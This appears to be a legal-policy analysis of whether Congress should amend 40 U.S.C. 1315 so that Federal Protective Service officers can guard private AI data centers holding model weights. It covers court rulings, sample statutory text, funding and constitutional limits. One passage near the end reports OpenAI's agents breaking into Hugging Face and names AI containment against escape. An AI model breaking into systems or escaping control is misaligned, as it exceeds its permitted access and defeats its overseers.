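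In late April 2026 the government fenced off the federal building in Eugene, including a plaza where people had protested for decades. Courthouse News' *Feds ordered to take down fence around Oregon agency offices* reported that GSA expected to keep the fence for about two years, to protect the building and its employees and to repair damage from protests in January. In a 26 June ruling in *Renshaw v. GSA* (2026), the judge called the fence the "effective elimination of a long-established public forum". A court had recognized the plaza as a public forum in 2014, even though it is on federal land.

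*Renshaw v. GSA* was a speech case against the landlord agency, so it has little bearing on FPS's powers. Together with *Longworth*, it suggests that officers may need more than a real security concern to restrict a place where the public has a right to speak. A private campus normally has no such place inside its gates, because the developer can exclude protesters under state trespass law. The public road outside is such a place. If people gathered there with megaphones to oppose a data center, FPS officers posted at an agency's hall could not silence them merely because the noise reached the hall.

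### What the Portland rulings left open

The best-known recent rulings on federal force outside a protected building came in March 2026, when two district judges limited the use of tear gas and similar weapons at the leased ICE building in Portland. Neither ruling decides anything about section 1315. In *REACH Community Development v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Baggio, 2026), brought by residents and owners of Gray's Landing, an apartment complex less than 100 feet away, Judge Amy Baggio barred federal officers from using chemical munitions in amounts likely to reach the apartments, except against an imminent threat to life. Three days later, in a case brought by protesters and journalists, Judge Michael Simon barred officers from using such weapons unless the target posed an imminent threat of physical harm.

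On 27 April a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to put both orders on hold during the government's appeals. In the neighbors' case, *REACH Community Development v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Tung (2026) wrote that the Constitution gives neighbors no right to be free from tear gas that officers use to control a crowd. In the protesters' case, *Dickinson v. Trump*, Lee (2026) wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown that officers meant to punish them for their speech, and that Simon's order was too broad in any event. The judges also paused the neighbors' case until the appeal is over, though Wilson and Brynelson (2026), in *Federal appeals court grants unrestricted use of crowd control weapons*, reported that they appeared to have thrown it out.

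The plaintiffs based their claims on constitutional rights, so the panel did not need to decide how far the off-property clause extends. Lee accepted that officers may use non-lethal force against people who block traffic or trespass, and so assumed that federal officers may act in the street just outside. But he was explaining what the First Amendment allows, so citing his order as approval of Mazzara's memo would overstate what he decided.

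Judge Ana de Alba's dissent in the neighbors' case contains the most useful evidence on necessity. She pointed out that Roberto Cantu, FPS's deputy director for the region, had said that protecting the building did not require force "down South Bancroft Street or South Moody Avenue", the streets it sits between. Yet Baggio had found that officers used large amounts of chemical munitions about two blocks away. If FPS's own official did not think force was needed there, the off-property clause would be a poor basis for using it.

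However, FPS officers may not have fired the gas. According to Baggio, FPS does not let its officers use CS, commonly called tear gas, while CBP and ICE do. CBP's launchers can affect an area up to 450 feet away. CBP and ICE have their own police powers under immigration and customs law, so they might justify some of their actions without section 1315. But if they were in the street only to protect the building, it is hard to see how they could claim to need to act farther from it than FPS did.

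### Thieves in the hall next door

Suppose an agency leases one locked hall on an AI developer's campus. The developer trains its models and keeps the weights in the hall across the corridor. The site is under proprietary jurisdiction. One night, thieves attack the developer's hall while two FPS officers are on duty in the agency's hall. Few protected sites have FPS officers stationed at them, so this example assumes more protection than the developer would probably have.

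The agency's lease covers only its own hall. Even the corridor is outside the protected property, so the officers need the off-property clause to act there. What they may do outside the hall depends on what the thieves are doing.

| What happens in the developer's hall | May FPS officers go in? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gunmen open fire | Yes | Bullets or the gunmen themselves could reach people in the agency's hall |
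| Intruders set fire to equipment | Yes, if the fire could spread or cut off shared power or cooling | It would endanger the agency's hall and the people in it |
| Burglars force a door and start removing servers | At first, to find out whether the agency's hall is in danger | The officers cannot yet tell what the burglars want |
| A technician with a valid badge copies the weights | No | Nothing threatens the agency's hall |
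| The thieves have already driven away with the drives | No, unless they also attacked the agency's hall | The danger is over, and the crime had no federal target |

The burglary is the hardest case. When the alarm sounds, a reasonable officer could suspect that the agency's hall is the real target or the next one, so crossing the corridor to check is a sensible way to protect it. If the officers find two unarmed people unbolting the developer's servers, and nothing suggests any interest in the agency, they have much less reason to be there. They should then call the local police and return to guarding the agency's hall.

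In practice, the officers would probably intervene. They could arrest the burglars under clause (C) for trade secret theft and argue that they came across the crime while doing their job. That argument is much stronger for officers who spent two minutes looking for a threat to the agency than for those who went over because the developer's security chief asked them to rescue the weights. If someone was beating a technician, they could also step in under the ordinary rule that anyone may defend another person from attack.

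The case against a thief could still succeed even if an FPS officer exceeded the authority granted by section 1315. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police arrested a man for a minor driving offense when state law required them to issue a summons instead. The Supreme Court held that the arrest did not violate the Fourth Amendment, because the police had probable cause, and it allowed the evidence they found. A court might treat a breach of section 1315 similarly. The officer could still face a lawsuit or discipline, so the limit would affect how FPS trains and assigns its officers even if thieves rarely went free because of a breach.

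Afterward, clause (E) might let FPS stay involved. If the burglars had also tried the agency's door, officers could investigate that attempt anywhere, including in the developer's hall and at the house of whoever paid for the break-in. They would need consent, a warrant or an emergency to enter private premises, but the developer would presumably consent. FPS could then pass evidence about the stolen weights to the FBI. If the burglars never touched anything federal, FPS would have no offense of its own to investigate. The stolen copy belonged to the developer, even though the agency used the same model in its own hall.

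### Why the developer still has no standing protection

A developer might argue that protecting the agency requires officers to patrol both halls regularly instead of waiting for an attack. The halls are so close, it could say, that any serious assault on one endangers the other.

This argument is somewhat persuasive when the threat is a bomb. Timothy McVeigh parked the Oklahoma City truck bomb on the street in front of the federal building in 1995, and a similar bomb at the developer's loading dock could destroy the agency's hall as well. FPS could reasonably want someone to check trucks before they got that close. The developer would also benefit from agreeing to checks at the campus gate, because they could keep a bomb away from its servers. But checks for bombs would not stop a technician from leaving with a storage drive.

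The patrols are much harder to justify as protection against theft. FPS can keep thieves out of the agency's hall by guarding the agency's own door, so it does not need to guard the developer's. A permanent patrol would also share the defect Hunt noticed in Broadview, where a security measure off federal property had no foreseeable end. FPS could more easily justify a temporary patrol after a specific threat against the agency, provided it ended the patrol when the threat passed.

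The developer also could not require FPS to help in an emergency. The off-property clause defines where officers may work but does not require them to respond to a neighbor's alarm. Courts are reluctant to create such a duty. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional claim by a woman whose local police had failed to enforce a restraining order against her husband. If the agency moved out, FPS would no longer have a reason to be on the campus.

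The officers may sometimes be right to stay where they are. Thieves who wanted something from the agency could attack the developer first to draw the officers away. If there were only two officers in the building and no sign of danger to their own hall, the officers would have good reason to lock the agency's door, call the local police and wait inside.

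## What Congress would have to change in section 1315

Congress could amend section 1315 to give FPS officers a standing duty to protect an AI developer's own data halls. The amendment could be short, but it would be harder to decide which facilities qualify, pay for the officers, and limit their powers to the places Congress intended.

### The words that keep private facilities out

Almost every operative provision of section 1315 refers to property that the federal government owns or occupies. Congress would have to add private compute facilities to each provision that it wanted to cover them.

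| Provision | Words that exclude a private facility | Amendment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "To the extent provided for by transfers"; "owned, occupied, or secured" | Add a class of covered compute facilities, free of the limit on transfers | The Secretary must protect them |
| (b)(1) | "owned or occupied" | Add the same class | Officers may serve there with police powers |
| (b)(2)(E) | "owned or occupied" | Add the same class | Officers may investigate crimes against the facility |
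| (c)(1) | "owned or occupied" | Add the same class | The Secretary may write rules for the facility, with up to 30 days in prison for breaking them |
| (e) | "owned or occupied" | Add the same class | State and local governments may agree to let officers enforce their laws there |
| Title | "public property" | Mention the new class | A defendant loses one argument for reading the new words narrowly |

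Changing only (a) would recreate the problem with the word "secured", because it would impose a duty to protect the building without giving clear police powers there. If Congress changed (a) and (b) but not (c)(1), an officer could arrest someone for stealing trade secrets but could not use Part 139 against someone who walked past a barrier into a server room. State trespass law would usually apply to that entry instead.

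Congress could leave subsection (d)(1) unchanged, because the new duty in subsection (a) would not depend on an agency's request. The arrest power in clause (C) needs no change either, since it already covers any federal felony.

Clause (E) needs more careful drafting because it refers to offenses "against property". A technician who copies model weights leaves the building and servers intact, so the definition of a covered facility should include the weights stored there.

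The Secretary would also have to write new rules under (c)(1), because screening under Part 139 depends on federal tenants and does not look for storage drives. A rule for compute facilities would have to specify who decides on screening and require checks at the exits.

### Sample wording and two test sites

Congress could make the main changes with one new sentence and one new subsection:

Congress could extend section 1315 to privately owned compute facilities with two additions. A new sentence at the end of subsection (a) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to protect each covered compute facility and the persons on it, regardless of the transfers mentioned in that subsection. A new subsection (h) would apply subsections (b), (c) and (e) to a covered compute facility as if the Federal Government occupied it. It would define such a facility as a privately owned building in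 the United States, or part of one, that the Secretary has certified for up to one year, including the model weights and equipment inside. The Secretary could certify a facility only if it stores the weights of an artificial intelligence model that a company uses, or intends to use, in interstate or foreign commerce; the Secretary of Commerce finds that theft of the weights would seriously harm national security; the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that private guards and local police cannot adequately protect the facility from a credible physical threat; and each owner and tenant consents in writing, with one of them agreeing to pay the full cost.

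Paragraph (1) makes the changes in the middle four rows of the table without rewriting each subsection. It applies only to the subsections it lists, so it would not make a covered building federally occupied under other laws, such as tax or zoning laws.

The wording splits the decision between two departments. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced AI models, so Commerce is better placed than DHS to judge what a thief could do with the weights. DHS knows more about guards and physical threats. Requiring both findings also prevents the Secretary of Homeland Security from bringing a building under protection simply by sending officers to it.

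Congress could instead use a numerical test, such as how much computing power a company used to train the model. Companies could check that more easily, but the number would go out of date quickly.

Suppose a developer keeps the weights of an unreleased model in a building it owns in a rural county, 40 minutes from the nearest police station. The FBI has warned the developer of a planned armed robbery. A second company runs a much larger data center in a city. The data center processes hospital records and runs a model whose weights anyone can download, and someone has threatened to burn the building down.

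| Condition | Rural building | City data center |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Weights used in commerce | Yes, because the developer intends to sell access | Yes |
| (B) Theft would seriously harm national security | Yes, if the Commerce Department finds that the model has dangerous capabilities | No, because anyone can already get the weights |
| (C) Guards and police are not enough | Probably | Doubtful, because police are close |
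| (D) Consent and payment | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Covered | Not covered |

On an ordinary day, the city data center may matter more to the public, since a fire there could endanger patients. The sample wording excludes it because that wording addresses theft. If Congress were more worried about sabotage, it could rewrite (B) to cover the harm from losing the building, but many ordinary data centers would then qualify. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers, according to Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's office (*Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers*, 2026).

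The rural building could also stop qualifying later. If another company released an equally capable model for anyone to download, stealing the developer's weights would no longer do much harm. This is why there is a one-year limit. The Secretary should also ask where else the developer keeps copies, because posting federal officers at one building does little good if another building with the same weights is poorly guarded.

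### Letting a private owner pay

The current DHS rule lets FPS charge only federal agencies, so an amendment would have to authorize FPS to charge private owners and keep the money. Without authority to keep it, FPS would generally have to deposit the money in the Treasury under 31 U.S.C. 3302 and could not spend it without an appropriation.

Congress should also specify what FPS may spend the money on. The U.S. Congress's June 2025 draft of the DHS spending bill made security fees available for protecting "federally owned and leased buildings" and for FPS operations. The version in the Congressional Record (2026) for 22 January starts the same way. Guarding a private building might count as an FPS operation, but FPS should not have to rely on that argument.

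The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) already has a program of this kind, the Reimbursable Screening Services Program, which lets airports, airlines and others pay TSA to screen people away from the main checkpoints. The House voted in July 2026 to extend and expand it, according to Ripon Advance's *Garbarino, Evans applaud House passage of their homeland security bills* (2026). Congress is evidently willing to let private companies pay for federal security staff, though the program is still a pilot and TSA screeners cannot arrest anyone.

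The "full cost" in the sample wording should include recruitment, training, supervision and leave, as well as the hours officers spend at the site. It should also include an allowance for lawsuits, because the federal government generally pays when its employees negligently injure people on the job. FPS would need the money in advance and for perhaps three years at minimum, even if the certification lapsed sooner, because it could not sensibly hire and train officers for a post that might end after twelve months.

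A police force that takes money from the company it guards also has a conflict of interest. Suppose an employee leaves with documents showing that the company lied to a regulator, and the company calls it theft and asks the officer at the door to make an arrest. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), people may disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but the officer can't easily tell whether the employee is doing that. The guidelines the Attorney General approves under subsection (f) could require officers to seal the material and call the FBI instead of handing it back to the company. Payments should go to FPS as a whole, and the company should have no say in which officers guard it.

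### Arrest powers for contract guards

FPS could more easily staff a private site with PSOs than with its own officers, but PSOs, who are contract guards, cannot make arrests. Representative Mike Ezell, a Mississippi Republican, proposed giving them something close to an arrest power in the *Federal Protective Service Reform Act of 2023*. The bill would have added a subsection to section 1315 allowing the Secretary to authorize contract guards to carry firearms. Guards with that authorization could have detained people without a warrant on the same grounds that let FPS officers make arrests.

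Ezell's bill also let guards use the power only if the suspect was in the area of the offense or in direct flight from it, and only to enforce laws relating to GSA's buildings and the property in them. Under the bill, a PSO who saw a visitor refuse an order to leave would have had clear federal authority to hold the visitor for that misdemeanor.

Ezell's bill had almost the same language on guards as an earlier House bill, the *FPS Improvement Act of 2015*. The House sent Ezell's bill to a subcommittee the day after he introduced it, and Congress Docket (2023), a bill-tracking site, lists no later action.

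The House has since focused on how well guards do their existing job. The *Personnel Oversight and Shift Tracking Act of 2025*, which it passed without opposition in September 2025, addresses covert tests and unstaffed guard posts. The bill specifies that it does not make contract guards federal employees, so they would not become eligible for police powers under it. Senators John Curtis and Maggie Hassan introduced a Senate version that November. As of June 2026, Congress Docket showed no action on the House bill since it reached the Senate.

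Ezell's wording covers only GSA's buildings, so Congress would have to adapt it for private compute facilities. Congress should probably also use the word "arrest", since a court may treat a long detention as one anyway. It should probably require the guard to hand the person to a police officer promptly, too. The case for the power is strongest at remote sites, where a PSO might have to hold a suspect for an hour. It is weaker in a state such as Virginia, where FPS could let armed guards use the arrest powers they already have under state law. PSOs have often failed screening tests, so Congress would have good reason to require extra training before granting the power.

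### Earlier attempts to reorganize or narrow the section

The U.S. Code lists no amendment to the text of section 1315 since Congress rewrote it in November 2002. Congress has passed laws about FPS since then, but they appear only as notes to the section. One from 2008 required the Secretary to write rules against awarding guard contracts to companies owned or run by people with felony convictions. Bills to change the section or replace the framework around it have failed.

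The *SECURE Facilities Act of 2011*, from Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Daniel Akaka, is the reorganization bill of most interest to a private owner. It defined the facilities under FPS protection as those GSA owns or leases "and other facilities at the discretion of the Secretary". The sponsors probably meant other agencies' buildings, because the bill referred throughout to federal facilities. Read alone, though, the phrase would give the Secretary nearly the power an AI company might want. For private owners of high-risk facilities, the sponsors proposed only that FPS encourage the use of trained dog teams.

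Representative Daniel Lungren introduced a House bill to reform FPS in July 2011. A 2015 House bill, which followed a 2014 version, would have moved FPS's powers to a new section but kept the old wording, including the mismatch between "owned, occupied, or secured" and "owned or occupied". It also would have required at least 1,318 field staff, well above the nearly 900 officers FPS had a decade later.

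After the 2020 deployments in Portland, most proposals sought to narrow the authority in section 1315. Representative Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *Prevent Federal Law Enforcement Abuse in the Protection of Federal Property Act* on 31 July 2020. The bill would have confined most felony arrests to federal property and the adjacent streets and sidewalks, unless officers were chasing someone or had an agreement with local authorities. It would also have required the felony to relate to federal property and officers to display their names.

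DeFazio's bill limited designation to employees "transferred" from GSA's old FPS office. Read literally, that would have excluded every officer FPS had hired since 2003. A bill meant to exclude other DHS agencies should instead refer to employees of the Federal Protective Service.

A broader bill from the same month, the Preventing Authoritarian Policing Tactics on America's Streets Act, did not focus on section 1315. According to PoliticusUSA (2020), its sponsors wanted to limit federal crowd control to federal property and its immediate vicinity unless both the mayor and the governor asked for help. The Senate bill had 42 cosponsors but did not advance past introduction (ProPublica, 2020). Supporters also offered it as an amendment to that year's defense bill. Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Suzanne Bonamici reintroduced it in the Senate and House in 2025.

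If Congress passed both that bill and an amendment covering compute facilities, the two could conflict. A covered data center would still be private property, so officers there might need a request from the mayor and governor before they could control a crowd at the gate. The drafters would have to decide which law took priority.

Ezell wanted to strike clause (F), the catchall, and DeFazio wanted to limit it to protecting the property in subsection (a). A bill that added compute facilities could therefore win over some skeptics by also narrowing clause (F). That would be a sensible trade, because with an explicit provision for compute facilities, nobody would need to read the catchall broadly to cover them.

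### Data center bills in 2025 and 2026

None of the recent proposals on AI or data centers appears to offer private facilities FPS protection. The closest is the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on 7 May 2026. It would give DHS 180 days to identify data centers that the government should treat as critical infrastructure and to send Congress a strategy for defending them and the communities nearby. DHS would have to consider their power lines, substations and water supply. The bill would not provide guards or give anyone police powers, but DHS's list could be a starting point for choosing facilities to certify.

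In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add language on AI containment to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Containment means preventing AI systems from escaping, which is a different problem from keeping thieves out. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package, which includes government access to advanced models before release, and tax and disclosure rules for data centers.

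Others want to make data centers their own critical infrastructure sector. Witnesses suggested this at a House hearing in April 2026, according to CyberScoop. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) also recommends it, along with federal standards for physical security. The think tank argues that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response when someone attacks a data center. A sector designation could give an agency that responsibility without stationing federal officers at data centers.

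### What other protection laws can teach a drafter

Other federal laws contain solutions to some of the drafting problems. As written, none would cover an ordinary AI company's building, but each has a feature worth copying.

| Law | What it covers | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 2672 | Defense Department property | Use one phrase for the property throughout, so that the duty, the officers and the rules cover the same places |
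| 42 U.S.C. 2201(k) | Energy Department property | Limit contract guards' arrests to the scene and direct flight from it |
| 18 U.S.C. 3056A | The White House, foreign embassies and other sites | Name any buildings the government does not own if federal police are to guard them |
| 42 U.S.C. 2201a | Nuclear plants and certain other sites | Consider giving private guards access to stronger weapons instead of sending federal officers |
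| 49 U.S.C. 28101 | Railroads | Build on police powers that a state has already given a company's own officers |

The embassy provision is the best precedent for standing protection of a building with no federal owner or tenant. The Secret Service's Uniformed Division guards foreign missions in Washington, and the President can direct it to protect missions elsewhere case by case. But the United States has treaty duties to protect embassies that do not extend to AI companies.

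### What the Constitution allows

Congress would have to rely mainly on its power over interstate and foreign commerce to police a private compute facility, because it has no general power to police private property. For federal buildings, it can rely on its power over the government's own property and operations.

Congress's power over interstate commerce is probably enough. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on guns near schools because the ban had too little to do with commerce, but it confirmed that Congress may protect people and things in interstate commerce. AI companies sell access to their models across state lines, and condition (A) in the sample wording requires a link of that kind. The Court is more cautious about ordinary local crime. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply a chemical weapons law to a woman who had tried to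 poison a romantic rival, because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such conduct. A rule against breaking into a server hall would therefore be on firmer legal ground than a rule against shouting in the parking lot.

Without the owner's consent, a permanent federal post on private land would probably be a taking that the government would have to pay for. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking even though California had let union organizers onto farms for only part of the year. Consent also lets officers enter without a warrant. Many developers rent their data centers, so the sample wording requires both the landlord and the tenant to agree.

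Neither of them can consent to everything on behalf of employees and visitors. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but generally not searches by private guards acting on their own. A company can make bag checks at the exit a condition of employment. But if FPS officers or PSOs carry out the checks, a thief's lawyer can argue that each search was unreasonable. Courts accept routine security searches, such as those at airports, but those searches have mostly been for weapons. Federal protection could make it slightly harder to search people for stolen weights. A company might do better to keep its own guards on the exit checks and have federal officers nearby to make arrests.

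State law would continue to apply, because certifying a building would not give the federal government legislative jurisdiction over the land. Officers would still need an agreement under subsection (e) to enforce state burglary law. Congress could not order local police to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local officials run background checks on gun buyers.

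State and local goodwill would therefore matter. The Congressional Research Service noted that some Oregon officials objected to the federal policing in Portland especially because neither the city nor the state had invited it. Section 2672 requires the Defense Department to consult local police before its civilian officers work outside its property. An amendment to section 1315 could require similar consultation, as well as notice to the governor before a certification took effect. A governor's veto would go further, but it could leave a facility unprotected because of an unrelated political dispute.

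Lawsuits would most likely arise over speech on nearby streets. Under the sample wording, officers would also have their off-property authority around a private campus, where local residents might be protesting about noise, water or electricity prices. Courts have already blocked a federal noise rule and a street fence near government buildings, and they would have even less reason to defer to officers protecting a company. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by adding one sentence: "No regulation under subsection (c) applies on a public street or sidewalk near a covered compute facility." Officers could still stop someone who threw a firebomb over the fence, because that is a federal crime regardless of Part 139.

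### Whether Congress should do it

FPS can protect a Social Security office but not a privately owned building that stores dangerous model weights. The main argument for the amendment is that private guards' powers vary by state, while FPS officers would have the same powers at every site, along with federal training and the authority to follow an investigation across state lines.

Congress could make guards' powers uniform without using FPS. It could give trained guards at certain facilities a limited federal arrest power, much as it lets some nuclear plant guards use heavier weapons. FPS has mostly dealt with offices, visitors and protests. An armed team trying to seize servers would be more like the threats that Energy Department guards prepare for.

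Reimbursement would answer most of the likely objection that taxpayers should not pay to guard some of the richest companies in the world, provided the charge covers the full cost. The arrangement could favor large developers, because small ones might struggle to pay, but a small developer whose weights met condition (B) would have to pay for serious security anyway.

Money does less to solve the shortage of officers, because FPS could not hire and train more of them quickly. Congress could forbid the Secretary to certify a site until FPS had added officers for it, so that federal buildings did not lose theirs. Even then, the Secretary might want to move those officers in an emergency, as FPS did for Portland in 2025. The officers a company had paid for could then be in another state when it needed them. If Congress banned such transfers, officers might have to stay at a quiet data center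 while a federal building was under attack.

The objection about wider federal policing is harder to answer. Once AI companies can buy federal police protection, chip factories, drug laboratories and pipeline operators will have a reasonable claim to it too. A Secretary could also staff the sites with officers from other DHS agencies, as the department did at federal buildings in 2020. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the new duty to FPS employees, keeping the two-department test, narrowing clause (F) and making the provision expire after five years. These limits would help, but a later Congress could loosen them more easily than it could create the program from scratch.

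The amendment would also do little to stop insiders, who are the most likely thieves, because an FPS officer would let a trusted technician in. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as those by outsiders. It adds that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers. Mandatory background checks, exit controls and limits on who can reach the weights would probably prevent more thefts than the amendment would, and Congress could require all of them without changing section 1315.

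Those requirements should therefore come first. Amending section 1315 makes sense mainly for a few places like the rural building, where an armed attack is a realistic threat and the police are far away. Congress could try the amendment at two or three such sites and have GAO report on what the officers did there. It could use its 2024 law on FPS recommendations as a model, which has a five-year limit and a GAO review.
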